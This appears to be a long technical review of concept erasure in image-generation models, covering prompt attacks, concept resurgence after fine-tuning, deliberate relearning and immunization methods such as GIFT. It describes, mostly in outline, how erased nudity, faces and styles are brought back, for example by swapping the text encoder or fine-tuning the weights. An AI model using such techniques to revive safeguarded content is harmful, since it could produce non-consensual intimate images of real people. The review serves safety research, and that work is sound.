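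Still, even a low rate of nudity matters when an attacker can keep trying. If each prompt that passed the test with ESD had a 7 per cent chance of producing nudity per image, an attacker would need 42 images for a 95 per cent chance of success. At five seconds an image, that takes three and a half minutes and no skill. The 7 per cent is an average, so the risk may vary widely between prompts.

Koma and colleagues trace the problem to how erasure methods choose starting noise during training. A concept may appear only from certain starting noises, so methods that choose noise at random waste many training steps on noise that wouldn't produce it. Erasure uses few steps because more would damage the rest of the model. The researchers' remedy generates an image from each of 20 candidate noises and uses a classifier to score how clearly the concept appears. It trains only on the four highest-scoring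 candidates, giving higher scores more weight.

Adding this to ESD reduced failures from 510 to 201 in 4,000 images, and adding it to a newer method called ACE reduced them from 491 to 60. Image quality improved slightly for ESD and fell slightly for ACE. Koma and colleagues used one classifier in training and a different one to judge the results, which makes it less likely that the models had just learned to fool a particular classifier. People who looked at 2,000 images from each method broadly agreed with the automatic scores. But any finite number of noises can miss a rare one that works, and Koma and colleagues don't claim to rule that out.

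### Training against the attacks

Adversarial training makes attacks part of the erasure process. It repeatedly searches for an input that brings the concept back, then trains the model to erase the concept for that input too. AdvUnlearn (2024) and STEREO (2025) are the best-known examples.

AdvUnlearn works well against attacks like those in its training. *TEA* (Farashah, Shi and colleagues, 2026) tested it on Stable Diffusion 1.4 with three sets of adversarial prompts for nudity, and the average attack success rate fell from 92.58 to 1.38 per cent. The CLIP score, which measures how well images match their prompts, fell from 31.45 to 29.17.

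In Xiang and colleagues' test with Taylor Swift's face, none of the six attacks that use prompts or embeddings ever succeeded against STEREO. But the model had barely lost the ability to draw the face, since the text-free probe still succeeded 94 per cent of the time, against 100 per cent for the original model. STEREO also made the model worse at drawing other things. It raised the Fréchet inception distance (FID), the other common measure of quality, from 14.0 to 18.3. FID compares a large set of generated images with a set of reference images, and lower is better.

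### Aligning the text encoder

Farashah and colleagues' own method, Text Encoder Alignment (TEA), leaves the image generator unchanged and retrains the text encoder so that a prompt containing the concept gets nearly the same embedding as a harmless version of that prompt. A language model wrote 50 explicit prompts and five harmless counterparts for each. A small network, the discriminator, learns to tell the two kinds of embedding apart, while the encoder learns to make them indistinguishable. A second training term keeps the embeddings of the harmless prompts close to their original values. The whole process takes about five seconds.

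The method rests on an inequality:

risk on concept prompts ≤ risk on harmless prompts + gap

"Risk" is the probability that the image shows the concept. The gap measures how well the best possible classifier can still tell concept embeddings from harmless ones. If it flags 60 per cent of concept embeddings and 55 per cent of harmless ones, the gap is 5 points. If harmless prompts produce nudity 1 per cent of the time, concept prompts can then produce it at most 6 per cent of the time.

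The guarantee covers only prompts drawn from the same distribution as the ones in the inequality, and an attacker can choose prompts from outside it. The attack tests are therefore better evidence than the inequality. On the three prompt sets, TEA reduced the average success rate on Stable Diffusion 1.4 from 92.58 to 1.14 per cent, about the same as AdvUnlearn. TEA's CLIP score fell from 31.45 to 30.72, a smaller drop than AdvUnlearn's. On Stable Diffusion 3.5, a newer flow-matching model, the success rate fell from 42.79 to 7.49 per cent and the CLIP score from 32.25 to 31.13. TEA's FIDs were 13.96 and 11.03, but Farashah and colleagues give none for the original models, so these don't show how much the method reduced image quality.

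TEA retrains only the encoder, which is a serious weakness for open weights. The denoising network can still generate everything it could before, so anyone with the weights can remove the safeguard by swapping in a different encoder. TEA makes more sense for a company that hosts its model. Farashah and colleagues also leave open whether the erasure would survive retraining.

### Redirecting the picture instead of the words

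VisualErase (Xiang et al., October 2026) trains the denoising network on pairs of pictures, one showing the concept and the other an edited copy without it. Xiang and colleagues used 109 pairs to erase nudity, adding clothing in the edited copies, and 50 pairs to erase Taylor Swift, replacing her face with an invented one.

The program adds noise to the latent of the original picture in the usual way, xₜ = aₜx₀ + bₜε. It then trains the network to make the noise estimate that would lead to the edited picture:

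target = (xₜ − aₜ × edited latent) / bₜ

For example, one entry of the latent might be 1.0 in the original picture and 0.2 in the edited one. With a = 0.8, b = 0.6 and noise of 0.5, the noisy value is 0.8 × 1.0 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 1.1. An ordinary network should estimate the noise as 0.5, which recovers the original 1.0. The new target for the noise estimate is (1.1 − 0.8 × 0.2) / 0.6, or about 1.57, which gives the edited value of 0.2, so the network learns to remove the concept as if it were noise.

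It learns this both with the picture's caption as the prompt and with an empty prompt. When Xiang and colleagues trained only with captions, the text-free probe still recovered Van Gogh's style 66 per cent of the time. The rate fell to 2 per cent when they trained only with the empty prompt, and to zero when they used both. This is good evidence that earlier methods leave the ability in place because they train on words. A further training term makes the network treat the edited pictures as the original model did. The FID rose from 14.0 to 22.0 without that term, but only to 14.7 with it.

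The next table shows the results for nudity on Stable Diffusion 1.4. The first three columns of figures give the percentage of cases in which nudity appeared. The second column of figures is for the most successful of six attacks that use prompts or embeddings.

| Method | Ordinary prompts | Strongest text attack | Text-free probe | FID | CLIP score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.6 | 70.5 | 42.4 | 14.0 | 26.6 |
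| ESD | 2.5 | 46.5 | 39.0 | 13.6 | 25.6 |
| UCE | 0.0 | 14.8 | 41.5 | 14.3 | 26.4 |
| MACE | 0.0 | 17.6 | 43.2 | 12.8 | 24.2 |
| AdvUnlearn | 0.0 | 49.3 | 44.9 | 15.4 | 24.1 |
| STEREO | 0.0 | 1.1 | 47.5 | 15.7 | 25.3 |
| VisualErase | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 15.5 | 26.6 |

VisualErase did almost as well on the other two concepts. No attack recovered Van Gogh's style, and none recovered Taylor Swift's face more than 8 per cent of the time. Three of the prompt attacks, including the one that reached 8 per cent, produced eight images that the face detector identified as Swift. Xiang and colleagues say none resembled her.

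These are the best results so far on attacks that don't change the weights, but they come from a single paper on one 2022 model. Several of its authors also developed the text-free probe, so they designed the defence with that test in mind. The Van Gogh tests used only 50 cases per attack, so an attack with a true success rate of up to about 6 per cent could have produced no successes. Unlike ESD, the method needs pictures of the concept, and a developer couldn't lawfully collect these for CSAM. Xiang and colleagues report no test of whether the erased concepts return after fine-tuning.

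### Why the success rates don't compare across papers

The zeros for nudity depend on how Xiang and colleagues counted. NudeNet, a widely used nudity detector, flagged 36 of 118 VisualErase images (30.5 per cent) from one of the attacks, while the stricter test used for the table found nudity in none of them. VisualErase sometimes covers a body with blur instead of clothing, and NudeNet often flags such images. NudeNet also flagged men's bare chests, suits of armour and puppets.

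Xiang and colleagues have a fair case for the stricter test, which requires recognizable anatomy. But they tuned it to avoid false alarms, and on 83 labelled images it raised none but missed 4 of the 19 that showed nudity. The choice of test also changes which method looks best. AdvUnlearn, at 23.2 per cent, did better than VisualErase on that same attack when the images were tested with NudeNet.

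Differences this large make it meaningless to compare rates from different papers. Against prompts from the same automated search, AdvUnlearn let through 1.1 per cent in Farashah and colleagues' test. In Xiang and colleagues' test, it let through 18.3 per cent when NudeNet was used to detect nudity and none under the stricter rule. Both teams used NudeNet, but Farashah and colleagues set a higher confidence threshold for counting a success. Xiang and colleagues also counted a case if either the attack or the ordinary prompt produced nudity.

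Quality scores vary in the same way. Unmodified Stable Diffusion 1.4 has a CLIP score of 31.45 in one of these papers and 26.6 in the other, because the prompts were different and the versions of the scoring model may have been too. Only results from the same test, such as the rows of one table, can show that one method is better than another.

### The FLUX.2 evaluation

Black Forest Labs' FLUX.2 is the best-documented case of something like concept erasure in a leading open-weight release. The company filtered nudity, pornography and known CSAM out of the training data, then put the models through several rounds of fine-tuning meant to suppress certain concepts. Before release, it commissioned an outside firm, Cinder, to test the models, and people judged the images. Black Forest Labs published the results itself in February 2026, and its account doesn't mention whether it paid Cinder.

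Cinder used about 3,800 prompts that sought NCII or CSAM, some with text alone and some with pictures to alter. Some prompts asked openly, some disguised the request, and others tried to build a forbidden image from harmless parts. For NCII, the people labelling the images judged whether the person was undressed and still identifiable, which a nudity detector can't do.

The five FLUX.2 models produced less than a tenth as many violations as other popular open-weight models. The fine-tuning had reduced violations by 77 to 98 per cent compared with earlier versions of the same models. The small [klein] models produced the fewest violations.

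Black Forest Labs published the rates only relative to the worst model, Hunyuan Image 3.0, so readers can't tell whether a tenfold difference means 5 per cent instead of 50 or 0.1 instead of 1. The comparison also somewhat favours FLUX.2, because Cinder tested early and intermediate versions and Black Forest Labs used the results to adjust the fine-tuning. Its rivals had no such chance to prepare for these tests. Even so, that bias would have to be very large to explain the whole tenfold difference, and the FLUX.2 models clearly resist prompt attacks better than their competitors.

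Black Forest Labs acknowledges that the evaluation didn't test fine-tuning or LoRAs. It expects its safeguards to be harder to undo than those of other models because an attacker would need more expertise, data and computing power, but it offers no measurements to support this.

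## Why fine-tuning brings erased concepts back

Concept erasure changes a model's weights. Fine-tuning changes them again, which can undo the erasure even if the training images have nothing to do with the erased concept. Suriyakumar, Alur and colleagues named this effect concept resurgence in *Unstable Unlearning* (2024). Ordinary fine-tuning, like the illustrator's in the earlier example, can cause it without any attacker.

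### Fine-tuning without harmful intent

Suriyakumar and colleagues applied seven erasure methods to Stable Diffusion 1.4, then fine-tuned each edited model on harmless images of the same general kind as the erased concept. In the largest test, they erased 100 celebrities, fine-tuned the model on a few hundred pictures of ten other celebrities, and prompted it to generate the original 100. They repeated the test with Iron Man, fine-tuning on pictures of other fictional characters, and with cars, ships and birds, fine-tuning on pictures of other objects. To test unsafe content, they erased hate, violence, harassment and self-harm, then fine-tuned on prompts that came from the same benchmark but had never produced an unsafe image.

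Automatic classifiers judged the results. The table gives the percentage of images that showed the erased concept before and after fine-tuning.

| Method | 100 celebrities | Three objects | Iron Man | Unsafe content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 14.4 → 95.0 | 19.2 → 99.0 | 0 → 10.0 | 54.7 → 84.0 |
| SDD | 55.6 → 96.5 | 0 → 35.5 | 0 → 10.0 | no result |
| EraseDiff | 0 → 69.3 | 0.2 → 99.5 | 0 → 36.7 | 31.7 → 87.6 |
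| Scissorhands | 7.5 → 89.3 | 39.9 → 99.9 | 0 → 13.3 | 40.3 → 84.8 |
| SalUn | 36.3 → 93.9 | 83.1 → 91.3 | 0 → 10.0 | 84.0 → 87.2 |
| MACE | 4.2 → 39.1 | 4.5 → 3.3 | 10.0 → 26.7 | 27.5 → 31.9 |
| UCE | 0.1 → 0.4 | 2.3 → 3.0 | 0 → 0 | 64.9 → 67.0 |

Fine-tuning removed nearly all of ESD's effect on celebrities. EraseDiff is more worrying, because a developer who tested the model at release would have found none of the 100 celebrities, yet after fine-tuning the classifier recognised them in more than two thirds of the images.

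Some of the other "after" figures look worse than they are. SalUn had barely erased the three objects before fine-tuning, so its final figure of 91.3 per cent, up from 83.1, is mostly due to that initial failure. The Iron Man test used only five prompts with five starting noises each, so 10 per cent amounts to two or three pictures. SDD has no result for unsafe content because erasing that content left the model unable to make usable images.

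Most of these tests were also run on Stable Diffusion 2.1 for three of the methods, with similar results. With ESD, recognition of the erased celebrities rose from 29.1 to 92.9 per cent and unsafe content from 15.5 to 78.0 per cent. With UCE, recognition of the celebrities rose only from 0.2 to 0.4 per cent.

Very little fine-tuning can bring erased concepts back. In a smaller test, a model from which MACE had erased ten celebrities began to generate them again after a fiftieth of the usual fine-tuning. With ESD, the effect also grew with the number of concepts erased, which is a problem for developers who need to remove many. The other six methods showed no such trend.

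### Erased concepts under unrelated prompts

A user may even get an erased concept without asking for it. Suriyakumar and colleagues prompted the fine-tuned models for objects they had not erased and counted the images that contained an erased object. In one example, a request for an aeroplane produced a car.

This was rare. Across 2,000 prompts, the highest rate was 0.77 per cent, or about 15 images, after SDD erased five objects. MACE and UCE stayed at or below 0.4 per cent, ESD was close to zero, and the other three methods produced no cases.

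The count probably overstates the effect of fine-tuning, because it includes every prompt that produced an erased object afterwards but not before, and some of those changes happen by chance. A fairer measure would subtract the prompts that produced an erased object before fine-tuning but not after. Still, at a rate of 0.77 per cent, a million images would include 7,700 unwanted ones, which would matter if the erased concept were nudity and the users were children.

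### The method that held

UCE barely changed, even under a harder test than the others. Suriyakumar and colleagues fine-tuned most of the models with LoRA. When that had no effect on UCE's erasure, they retrained all of the model's weights, and the celebrities still didn't return.

The researchers suggest that UCE's erasure survives fine-tuning because its closed-form edit maps a celebrity's name directly to something general, such as "a person". MACE instead edits the words around the name and then adds some training. The celebrities UCE had erased also stayed erased when the researchers fine-tuned only the cross-attention layers, where UCE makes its edit. This is evidence against another possible explanation, that fine-tuning mostly changes weights that UCE leaves alone.

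UCE's rate of unsafe content was just as stable, at 64.9 per cent before fine-tuning and 67.0 per cent after, but UCE had removed hardly any of this content in the first place. The test used prompts that had produced inappropriate images at least 70 per cent of the time in the original benchmark. A small rise after fine-tuning suggests that a safeguard is robust only if the rate was low at the start.

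UCE's starting rate also varies widely between studies. Three teams used it to erase golf balls from Stable Diffusion 1.4. Afterwards, classifiers still found a golf ball in 1 per cent of the images in George, Dasaraju and colleagues (2025), *The Illusion of Unlearning*, in 68.5 per cent in Liu and Zhang (2025), *Erased or Dormant?*, and in 80 per cent in Aladawi, Alam and Karray (2026), *Projected Gradient Unlearning for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*. Aladawi and colleagues attribute their result to UCE's sensitivity to its settings. The teams used different classifiers, but that is very unlikely to explain a gap of 79 percentage points. A developer who chooses UCE for its stability therefore first has to check that the erasure worked.

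George and colleagues also found UCE less stable than the celebrity test suggests. They fine-tuned edited models on ten subjects in turn, using a classifier to discard any training image that showed the erased concept. With UCE, the rate for the actor Brad Pitt rose from 4 to 24 per cent, compared with 68 per cent for the unedited model, and the rate for golf balls rose from 1 to 11 per cent. ESD did much worse, with the rate rising from 3 to 54 per cent for Pitt and from 0 to 54 per cent for golf balls.

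Whether George and colleagues' results show a revival of nudity depends on how "revival" is defined. The unedited model produced nudity 95 per cent of the time. After fine-tuning, the rate rose from 24 to 73 per cent for ESD, from 16 to 70 for MACE, and from 0 to 61 for Receler, whose developers had trained it against adversarial prompts. But George and colleagues counted a concept as revived only if the images also matched their prompts almost as well as the original model's did. By that rule, nudity was not revived in MACE or Receler, though most of their images contained it. The test used only 20 prompts, but the rises of more than 50 points for MACE and Receler are too large to dismiss.

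### Does it matter what the new images show?

In the tests described so far, the fine-tuning images were fairly close to the erased concept. In *SPQR*, Alam, Saadi and colleagues (2025) took models treated with 11 erasure methods and fine-tuned them on more distant images, several thousand captioned photographs of everyday scenes. They then tested the models with prompts for violence, nudity and other unsafe content.

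Safety still declined for some methods. AdvUnlearn, which had resisted prompt attacks well in Farashah and colleagues' tests, was one of the two worst. UCE and RECE, a newer method built on UCE, were the most stable. Fine-tuning with LoRA usually did less damage than retraining every weight, but AdvUnlearn did even worse with LoRA. Arabic or Hindi captions tended to do more harm than English ones.

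The ranking is more useful than the scores behind it. Alam and colleagues define robustness as

R = 1 / (1 + exp(Δ))

where Δ is the rise in the percentage of unsafe images. No change gives a score of 0.5. AdvUnlearn's score of 0.159 then corresponds to a rise of only 1.7 percentage points, which is hard to square with the "severe robustness collapse" that the paper describes. The published scores don't all fit the formula, either. SalUn's safety score implies that 0.2 per cent of its images were unsafe before fine-tuning. The rate could therefore fall by at most 0.2 points, which caps R at 0.55, but the paper gives 0.726. Unless the two scores come from different sets of prompts, something is wrong with one of them.

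The benchmark gives good evidence that the model's owner may not notice the change. After fine-tuning, image quality, measured by FID, improved for all 11 methods, and images matched their prompts as well as before or better. Someone who judged a fine-tuned model by its ordinary pictures would think the training had gone well.

The two studies also suggest that resurgence depends on how closely the new images resemble the erased concept, which fits the usual explanation. In Suriyakumar and colleagues' test, LoRA training on other celebrities undid nearly all of ESD's erasure. In Alam and colleagues' test, ESD stayed safe after LoRA training on everyday scenes. The comparison is loose because the studies erased different concepts and used different amounts of training.

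### Why unrelated images can restore a concept

Fine-tuning uses the gradient to move the weights in the direction that most quickly reduces the error on the new images. Erasure has already moved the weights away from the values that produced the concept. If the new direction points even slightly back toward those values, fine-tuning partly reverses the erasure.

In a toy model with only two weights, the forgotten concept might lie in the direction (1, 0) while fine-tuning pushes the weights in the direction (0.1, 0.995). These directions are about 84 degrees apart, so they are almost unrelated, but each fine-tuning step of length 1 still moves the first weight by 0.1. Ten steps move it by 1, as far as one step of the same length straight toward the forgotten concept would.

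The distance also depends on curvature, which measures how sharply the error rises as a weight moves away from its best value. If the error is a simple bowl, the distance to its lowest point is

distance = gradient / curvature

With a curvature of 1 in both directions, the first weight has to move 0.1 and the second 0.995. If the curvature in the forgotten direction is only 0.05, the first weight has to move further, by 0.1 / 0.05 = 2. That is about twice as far as the second weight moves, even though the gradient pointed almost entirely in the second weight's direction.

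Suriyakumar and colleagues prove something similar for a linear diffusion model, in which the whole network is a single matrix W and the noise estimate is Wxₜ. They assume that erasure was perfect, so W gives no output in the forgotten directions. With the noisy latent written as xₜ = aₜx₀ + bₜε, as before, they show that

gradient in the forgotten directions ≥ 2bₜ√γ

γ (gamma) measures the overlap, from 0 to 1, between the forgotten directions and the directions of the fine-tuning gradients. In the illustration, √γ = 0.1 and bₜ = 0.5, so the bound is 2 × 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.1. The bound is larger when the latent contains more noise.

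A second bound limits how much the weights can change. It has the curvature, aₜ²λ + bₜ², in its denominator, where λ is the greatest amount by which the new images vary in any forgotten direction. The weights can therefore change more when the new images vary less in those directions. Suriyakumar and colleagues conclude that some resurgence is inevitable whenever there is any overlap.

That conclusion holds for the linear model with perfect erasure, but the paper does not establish whether it extends to real networks. A U-Net's noise estimate is not a linear function of its input, and most of the methods tested hadn't erased the concepts perfectly. The proof also doesn't establish how much training it takes before a face becomes recognisable. In practice the effect can be too small to matter, as it was with UCE.

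Even in the linear model, the bound may be uninformative. It uses the smallest overlap between any fine-tuning direction and the forgotten ones, so a single fine-tuning direction at right angles to the forgotten ones makes γ zero, however much the others overlap. Another of the paper's results shows that fine-tuning produces a gradient in the forgotten directions whatever the new images show, because the model has to estimate noise in every direction. The linear model therefore helps explain why erased concepts return so easily, but developers can't use it to determine which images are safe to train on.

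Aladawi and colleagues use overlap to explain why versions of ESD differ. Ordinary fine-tuning changes the weights that ESD-u edits, so it can reverse that edit directly, whereas ESD-x edits only cross-attention. In their tests, golf balls returned almost at once after ESD-u and later after ESD-x. Van Gogh's style returned late after ESD-u and not at all after ESD-x. They suggest that a style is harder to restore because it is spread across many layers, while an object is stored more compactly. This is plausible, but one style and one object are too few to establish a general rule.

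### Deliberate relearning

An attacker who has the weights can deliberately fine-tune the model to produce the erased concept again. To measure how well this works, Liu and Zhang used ESD and UCE to erase ten objects, including a church, a parachute and a garbage truck, from Stable Diffusion 1.4, then tried to restore each one with two kinds of fine-tuning. The table gives the average percentage of images in which a classifier recognised the object.

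| Erasure method | Original model | After erasure | After first kind of relearning | After second kind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 74.9 | 0.5 | 76.7 | 47.0 |
| UCE | 74.9 | 11.2 | 48.8 | 58.3 |

The first kind of relearning completely reversed ESD. UCE, which had held up well against harmless fine-tuning, lost much of its effect under both kinds of relearning. A test with unrelated images therefore can't show that an erasure is tamper-resistant, meaning that it survives deliberate changes to the weights.

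The averages combine very different results for different objects. After UCE, the first kind of relearning raised the share of images showing French horns from 2.5 to 99.3 per cent, but raised the share showing tench, a kind of fish, only from 0 to 4.5 per cent. Golf balls should be considered separately because UCE had left them in more than two thirds of the images.

Relearning (t₁ in the security game) took less than seven minutes on one consumer graphics card. But Liu and Zhang timed it only for the cassette player, which the original model drew recognisably in just 6.8 per cent of images, so their timing does not show how long it takes to restore a concept that the model once drew well.

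The results for five painters' styles are harder to believe. The similarity between images and a written description of Caravaggio's style was 0.226 for the original model and 0.971 after ESD and relearning. Even a good match usually scores around 0.3 on this type of measure, so the 0.971 probably reflects a problem with the measurement.

In *Concept Score Relearning* (September 2026), Tae, Zhang and colleagues raised the average success rate for nudity across six erasure methods from 7.6 to 50.5 per cent on FLUX.1-dev and from 8.6 to 40.3 per cent on Stable Diffusion 1.4.

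This test assumed that the attacker also had the original model from before the erasure. That is realistic for these two models, whose originals are public, but there is little point in attacking the erased model when the original can simply be used instead. Some developers may erase a concept before release and keep the original private, as Black Forest Labs appears to have done with FLUX.2. The success rates don't show how hard it would be to attack a model released that way. They also don't show how much of the concept an erased model retained, because it may have relearned the concept from the original during the attack.

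### Suppression or fast relearning?

Liu and Zhang conclude that ESD and UCE suppress concepts without removing them, but their results are also consistent with complete removal followed by fast relearning. Stable Diffusion 1.4 quickly learned to draw Sprigatito, although nothing about that character could have been hidden in its weights. Similarly, a model that had completely lost the concept of a parachute could still draw fabric, ropes and sky, which might help it relearn parachutes quickly.

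A control model that never learned the concept would help distinguish between the two explanations. Researchers would train two models from scratch on the same data, but with parachutes removed from one model's training set. They would erase parachutes from the model that had seen them, fine-tune both models in the same way, and measure how long each took to reach the same success rate. If the erased model needed two minutes and the other needed forty, the erasure must have left much of the concept in the model. If both needed forty, the erasure had removed about as much as filtering the data would have. Neither Liu and Zhang nor Suriyakumar and colleagues ran this control, which would be expensive for a large model but feasible for a small one.

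Harmless fine-tuning is less dangerous than fine-tuning meant to restore an erased concept, but it gives better evidence, at least for faces, that the concept was suppressed rather than removed. Pictures of ten other celebrities contain no information about what Andrew Garfield looks like, so when a model draws him again after training on them, his face must have been in the weights all along.

This argument is weaker for broad concepts such as nudity or violence, which a model may be able to assemble from harmless parts. Even Friedrich and colleagues' model trained without unsafe images became 8.7 points more unsafe after harmless fine-tuning, so a rise in unsafe output doesn't prove that a model kept anything its developer tried to erase. ESD's 29-point rise on unsafe content is much larger, but the tests differed too much for a direct comparison.

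Researchers can also look for remaining knowledge without changing the weights. Lu, Kriplani and colleagues (2025), in *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?*, erased ten objects and three art styles from Stable Diffusion 1.4, then searched for an embedding that would bring each one back. Models treated with UCE showed the concept 4.4 per cent of the time with ordinary prompts and 71.2 per cent of the time with the search. The rate with the search was 6.3 per cent for STEREO and 0.6 per cent for gradient ascent, which trains the model to do worse on the concept.

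The more thorough erasure methods did more damage to the models' ability to draw unrelated concepts. Models treated with UCE drew them correctly 75 per cent of the time, compared with about 53 per cent for STEREO and 52 per cent for gradient ascent.

In a second test, the original model carried out the first ten of 50 generation steps and the erased model finished the picture. The concept appeared in 62.1 per cent of the UCE images and 21.2 per cent of the STEREO images, so even STEREO's erasure looked less thorough here. But the unfinished picture may already contain the outline of a church or a dog, which a model that never learned the concept might also complete, so this test needs the same control as the fine-tuning experiments.

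Together with the celebrity results, these figures suggest that how well an erasure survives fine-tuning is separate from how much of the concept it removes. UCE was the most stable method under harmless fine-tuning, but it also left the most of the erased concepts in the model. It seems to break the link between a name and a picture in a way that ordinary training doesn't repair. *An Illusion of Unlearning?* describes a similar pattern in image-recognition models, where many unlearning methods seem to work mainly because the last layer no longer matches the features it receives. A diffusion model has no such last layer, so this is only an analogy.

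Whether the concept was hidden or the model relearned it quickly makes little difference to an attacker who intends to fine-tune. It matters to everyone else, because a model that only suppresses a person's face may start to generate it again after somebody fine-tunes the model for another purpose. A model that has really lost the face can't regain it by accident from pictures of other people.

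## Training weights to resist fine-tuning

Most erasure methods stop a model from producing a concept but do nothing to make the concept harder to relearn. Some researchers have therefore tried to prevent relearning through a method called immunization. Before release, the developer trains the model towards weights from which harmful fine-tuning works badly but harmless fine-tuning still works well. The aim is to increase tamper resistance, the degree to which a safeguard survives deliberate changes to the weights.

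### The target

Creţu and colleagues' goal for open-weight models is that adapting one to a forbidden purpose should take about as many resources as training a new one from scratch. By this measure of tamper resistance, a defence that lengthens a fine-tuning run from 16 minutes to three hours is a real improvement but still many thousands of times too weak.

Many papers call a safeguard "robust" when they mean something less demanding than tamper resistance. Mansi and colleagues want unlearning to erase the concept, preserve the model's other abilities and do both efficiently, and by "robustness" they mainly mean resistance to prompts. AdvUnlearn resisted prompts but weakened under harmless fine-tuning. UCE mostly withstood harmless fine-tuning but weakened under deliberate relearning, which is the only one of these tests that measures tamper resistance.

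Completely removing a concept wouldn't be enough either, since the Sprigatito experiment showed that a model can quickly learn a concept it has never seen. An immunized model therefore has to learn the forbidden concept much more slowly than a model that never knew it.

### Simulating the attacker

Most immunization methods simulate the attack during training. The developer fine-tunes a temporary copy of the model on forbidden images, measures how well this worked, and adjusts the original weights so that it works less well next time. This makes it a two-level optimization, with the attacker's training nested inside the developer's:

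inner level: θ′ = θ − α∇L_harm(θ)

outer level: choose θ to minimize −L_harm(θ′) + λL_safe(θ)

θ stands for the weights that the developer will release, and L_harm is the model's error in estimating the noise in forbidden images. The gradient ∇L_harm points in the direction in which that error rises fastest, so the attacker moves the weights the opposite way, by an amount that depends on the step size α. The result is θ′, the weights after the attack. A real simulation may take several such steps. At the outer level, the minus sign means that the developer wants the error on forbidden images to stay high even after the attack. L_safe is the error on harmless images, and λ sets how much the developer cares about it. A stricter version would measure L_safe after a simulated round of harmless fine-tuning, to preserve the model's ability to learn as well as what it can already draw.

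Suppose two sets of weights, A and B, both have an error of 1.0 on forbidden images, so neither can draw them. The simulated attack lowers the error to 0.1 for A but only to 0.8 for B. On harmless images, A has an error of 0.10 and B has an error of 0.15. With λ = 2, A scores −0.1 + 2 × 0.10 = 0.1 and B scores −0.8 + 2 × 0.15 = −0.5. The developer chooses B because a lower score is better, but would have chosen A after testing the models only before the attack.

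IMMA (Zheng and Yeh, 2024) applies this design to Stable Diffusion, starting from a model that has already undergone concept erasure. Meta-Unlearning (Gao et al., 2025) also simulates attacks, but it trains the model so that relearning an erased concept degrades related harmless concepts. Aladawi and colleagues object that this degradation occurs whether the user is malicious or legitimate.

Simulated attacks have to be short because the developer repeats them throughout training. If each of 1,000 training steps included a 1,000-step attack, the developer would have to compute a million attack steps. The developer must therefore hope that weights trained to resist a short attack will also resist a long one.

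### GIFT

Abdalla, Shaheen and colleagues (2025) designed *GIFT* to keep IMMA's resistance while doing less damage to the rest of the model. Like IMMA, it uses two levels, but neither simulates an attack. The lower level trains the model on safe images in the ordinary way. The upper level trains only the cross-attention layers on forbidden images, using a loss designed to destroy what the model has learned about them. In practice, the program alternates between the two.

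The upper-level loss has two parts:

L_immunize = −(error on forbidden images) + β × (distance of the internal activations from noise)

Minimizing the first part makes the model worse at estimating the noise in forbidden images. When the model processes a forbidden image, the second part pushes each layer's activations, the numbers it passes to the next layer, toward a set of random numbers. These have the same mean and variance as the layer's activations, which is meant to limit how far the weights drift. β sets the balance between the two parts.

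Abdalla and colleagues justify the second part with the data processing inequality, a result from information theory. A model's output can't contain more information about its input than the earlier layers pass on. A model might therefore give bad output while its inner layers still represent the concept well, and fine-tuning would only need to repair the last few steps. Scrambling the inner layers should mean that this repair is no longer enough. But the inequality applies only to the current weights, and an attacker changes the weights and supplies new images of the concept. It is therefore a reason to expect slower relearning, but it doesn't set a minimum time.

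The mathematical case for alternating the two kinds of training is similarly modest. After one step of each, the weights are approximately

new weights ≈ old weights − α_P g_P − α_I g_I + α_P α_I H g_P

where g_P and g_I are the gradients for preservation and immunization, α_P and α_I are the step sizes, and H describes the curvature of the immunization loss. Adding the two losses together would give everything except the last term. Abdalla and colleagues call that term crucial, because it adjusts the immunization step for the preservation step just before it. But it contains both step sizes, so if each were 0.001, the term would be multiplied by one millionth and would matter only where the curvature was very large. A simpler explanation for GIFT's better preservation is that it keeps training the model on safe pictures.

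Abdalla and colleagues tested GIFT on Stable Diffusion 1.5, immunizing the model separately against each of 26 objects, 10 artists' styles and sexual content. They split the forbidden images into one set for immunization and another for the attack. They compared GIFT with IMMA and, depending on the test, with ESD or an undefended model.

On objects, GIFT blocked relearning somewhat less well than IMMA on average, though about as well in some cases. It left models much better able to learn harmless concepts. For example, a model immunized with GIFT against one toy tortoise could still learn to draw a particular bass guitar, while the IMMA version learned it poorly. A bass guitar has little in common with a toy tortoise, though, so another soft toy would have been a harder test.

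The ESD model relearned Van Gogh's style within 100 steps, while GIFT blocked the style completely until about step 600. After that, the GIFT model began to reproduce its training pictures but still couldn't apply the style to a new subject, such as a cat. Abdalla and colleagues consider this an acceptable compromise. This is reasonable, because an attacker gains little from a model that only copies pictures the attacker already has.

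The longest test ran to 2,500 steps of fine-tuning on sexual content. At 500, 1,000 and 2,500 steps, the GIFT model still produced noisy or failed images when asked for such content, but it could learn a harmless subject. The ESD model learned both, and IMMA partly blocked both. An extra 1,000 steps of harmless training after immunization made GIFT better at learning harmless material. It also made the model more resistant to learning harmful material, which Abdalla and colleagues did not expect and cannot explain.

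The evidence for 2,500 steps is a set of example pictures, not a success rate over many attempts. It also applies only to sexual content, since Van Gogh's style had partly returned after 600 steps. GIFT needs representative images of whatever it is meant to block, so it can't be used directly against CSAM, and Abdalla and colleagues haven't yet extended it to several concepts at once.

### Projected Gradient Unlearning

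Aladawi and colleagues' Projected Gradient Unlearning (April 2026) is a short extra round of training for a model after concept erasure. Whether it could stop an attacker depends on who must apply the projection. If it is the person fine-tuning the model, an attacker will skip it, and the method protects only against accidents.

According to the published algorithm, the developer applies it, in two phases:

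1. The developer runs the model on prompts for harmless concepts that look like the erased one. For a golf ball, these include pearls, eggs and ping-pong balls. The program records the inputs to each layer and finds the main directions in which they vary.
2. The developer trains the model for another 100 steps. Before each step, the program removes the part of the gradient that lies in those directions.

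Suppose a layer has two weights, (5, 2), and the harmless concepts all give it inputs in the direction (1, 0). If the gradient is (3, 4), the program removes the 3 and leaves (0, 4). With a step size of 0.1, the weights become (5, 1.6). The output for the harmless input (1, 0) is still 5, as it was before the extra training.

This is a guarantee for the harmless concepts, but the paper also claims that the projection "ensures that subsequent fine-tuning cannot undo the achieved erasure", which doesn't follow. If somebody later fine-tunes the released model and gets the same gradient of (3, 4), both weights will move, to (4.7, 1.2), because nothing in the file removes the 3. Some passages describe projecting the later fine-tuning updates too. The claim would then be correct if the person fine-tuning cooperated, as an illustrator might, but an attacker wouldn't.

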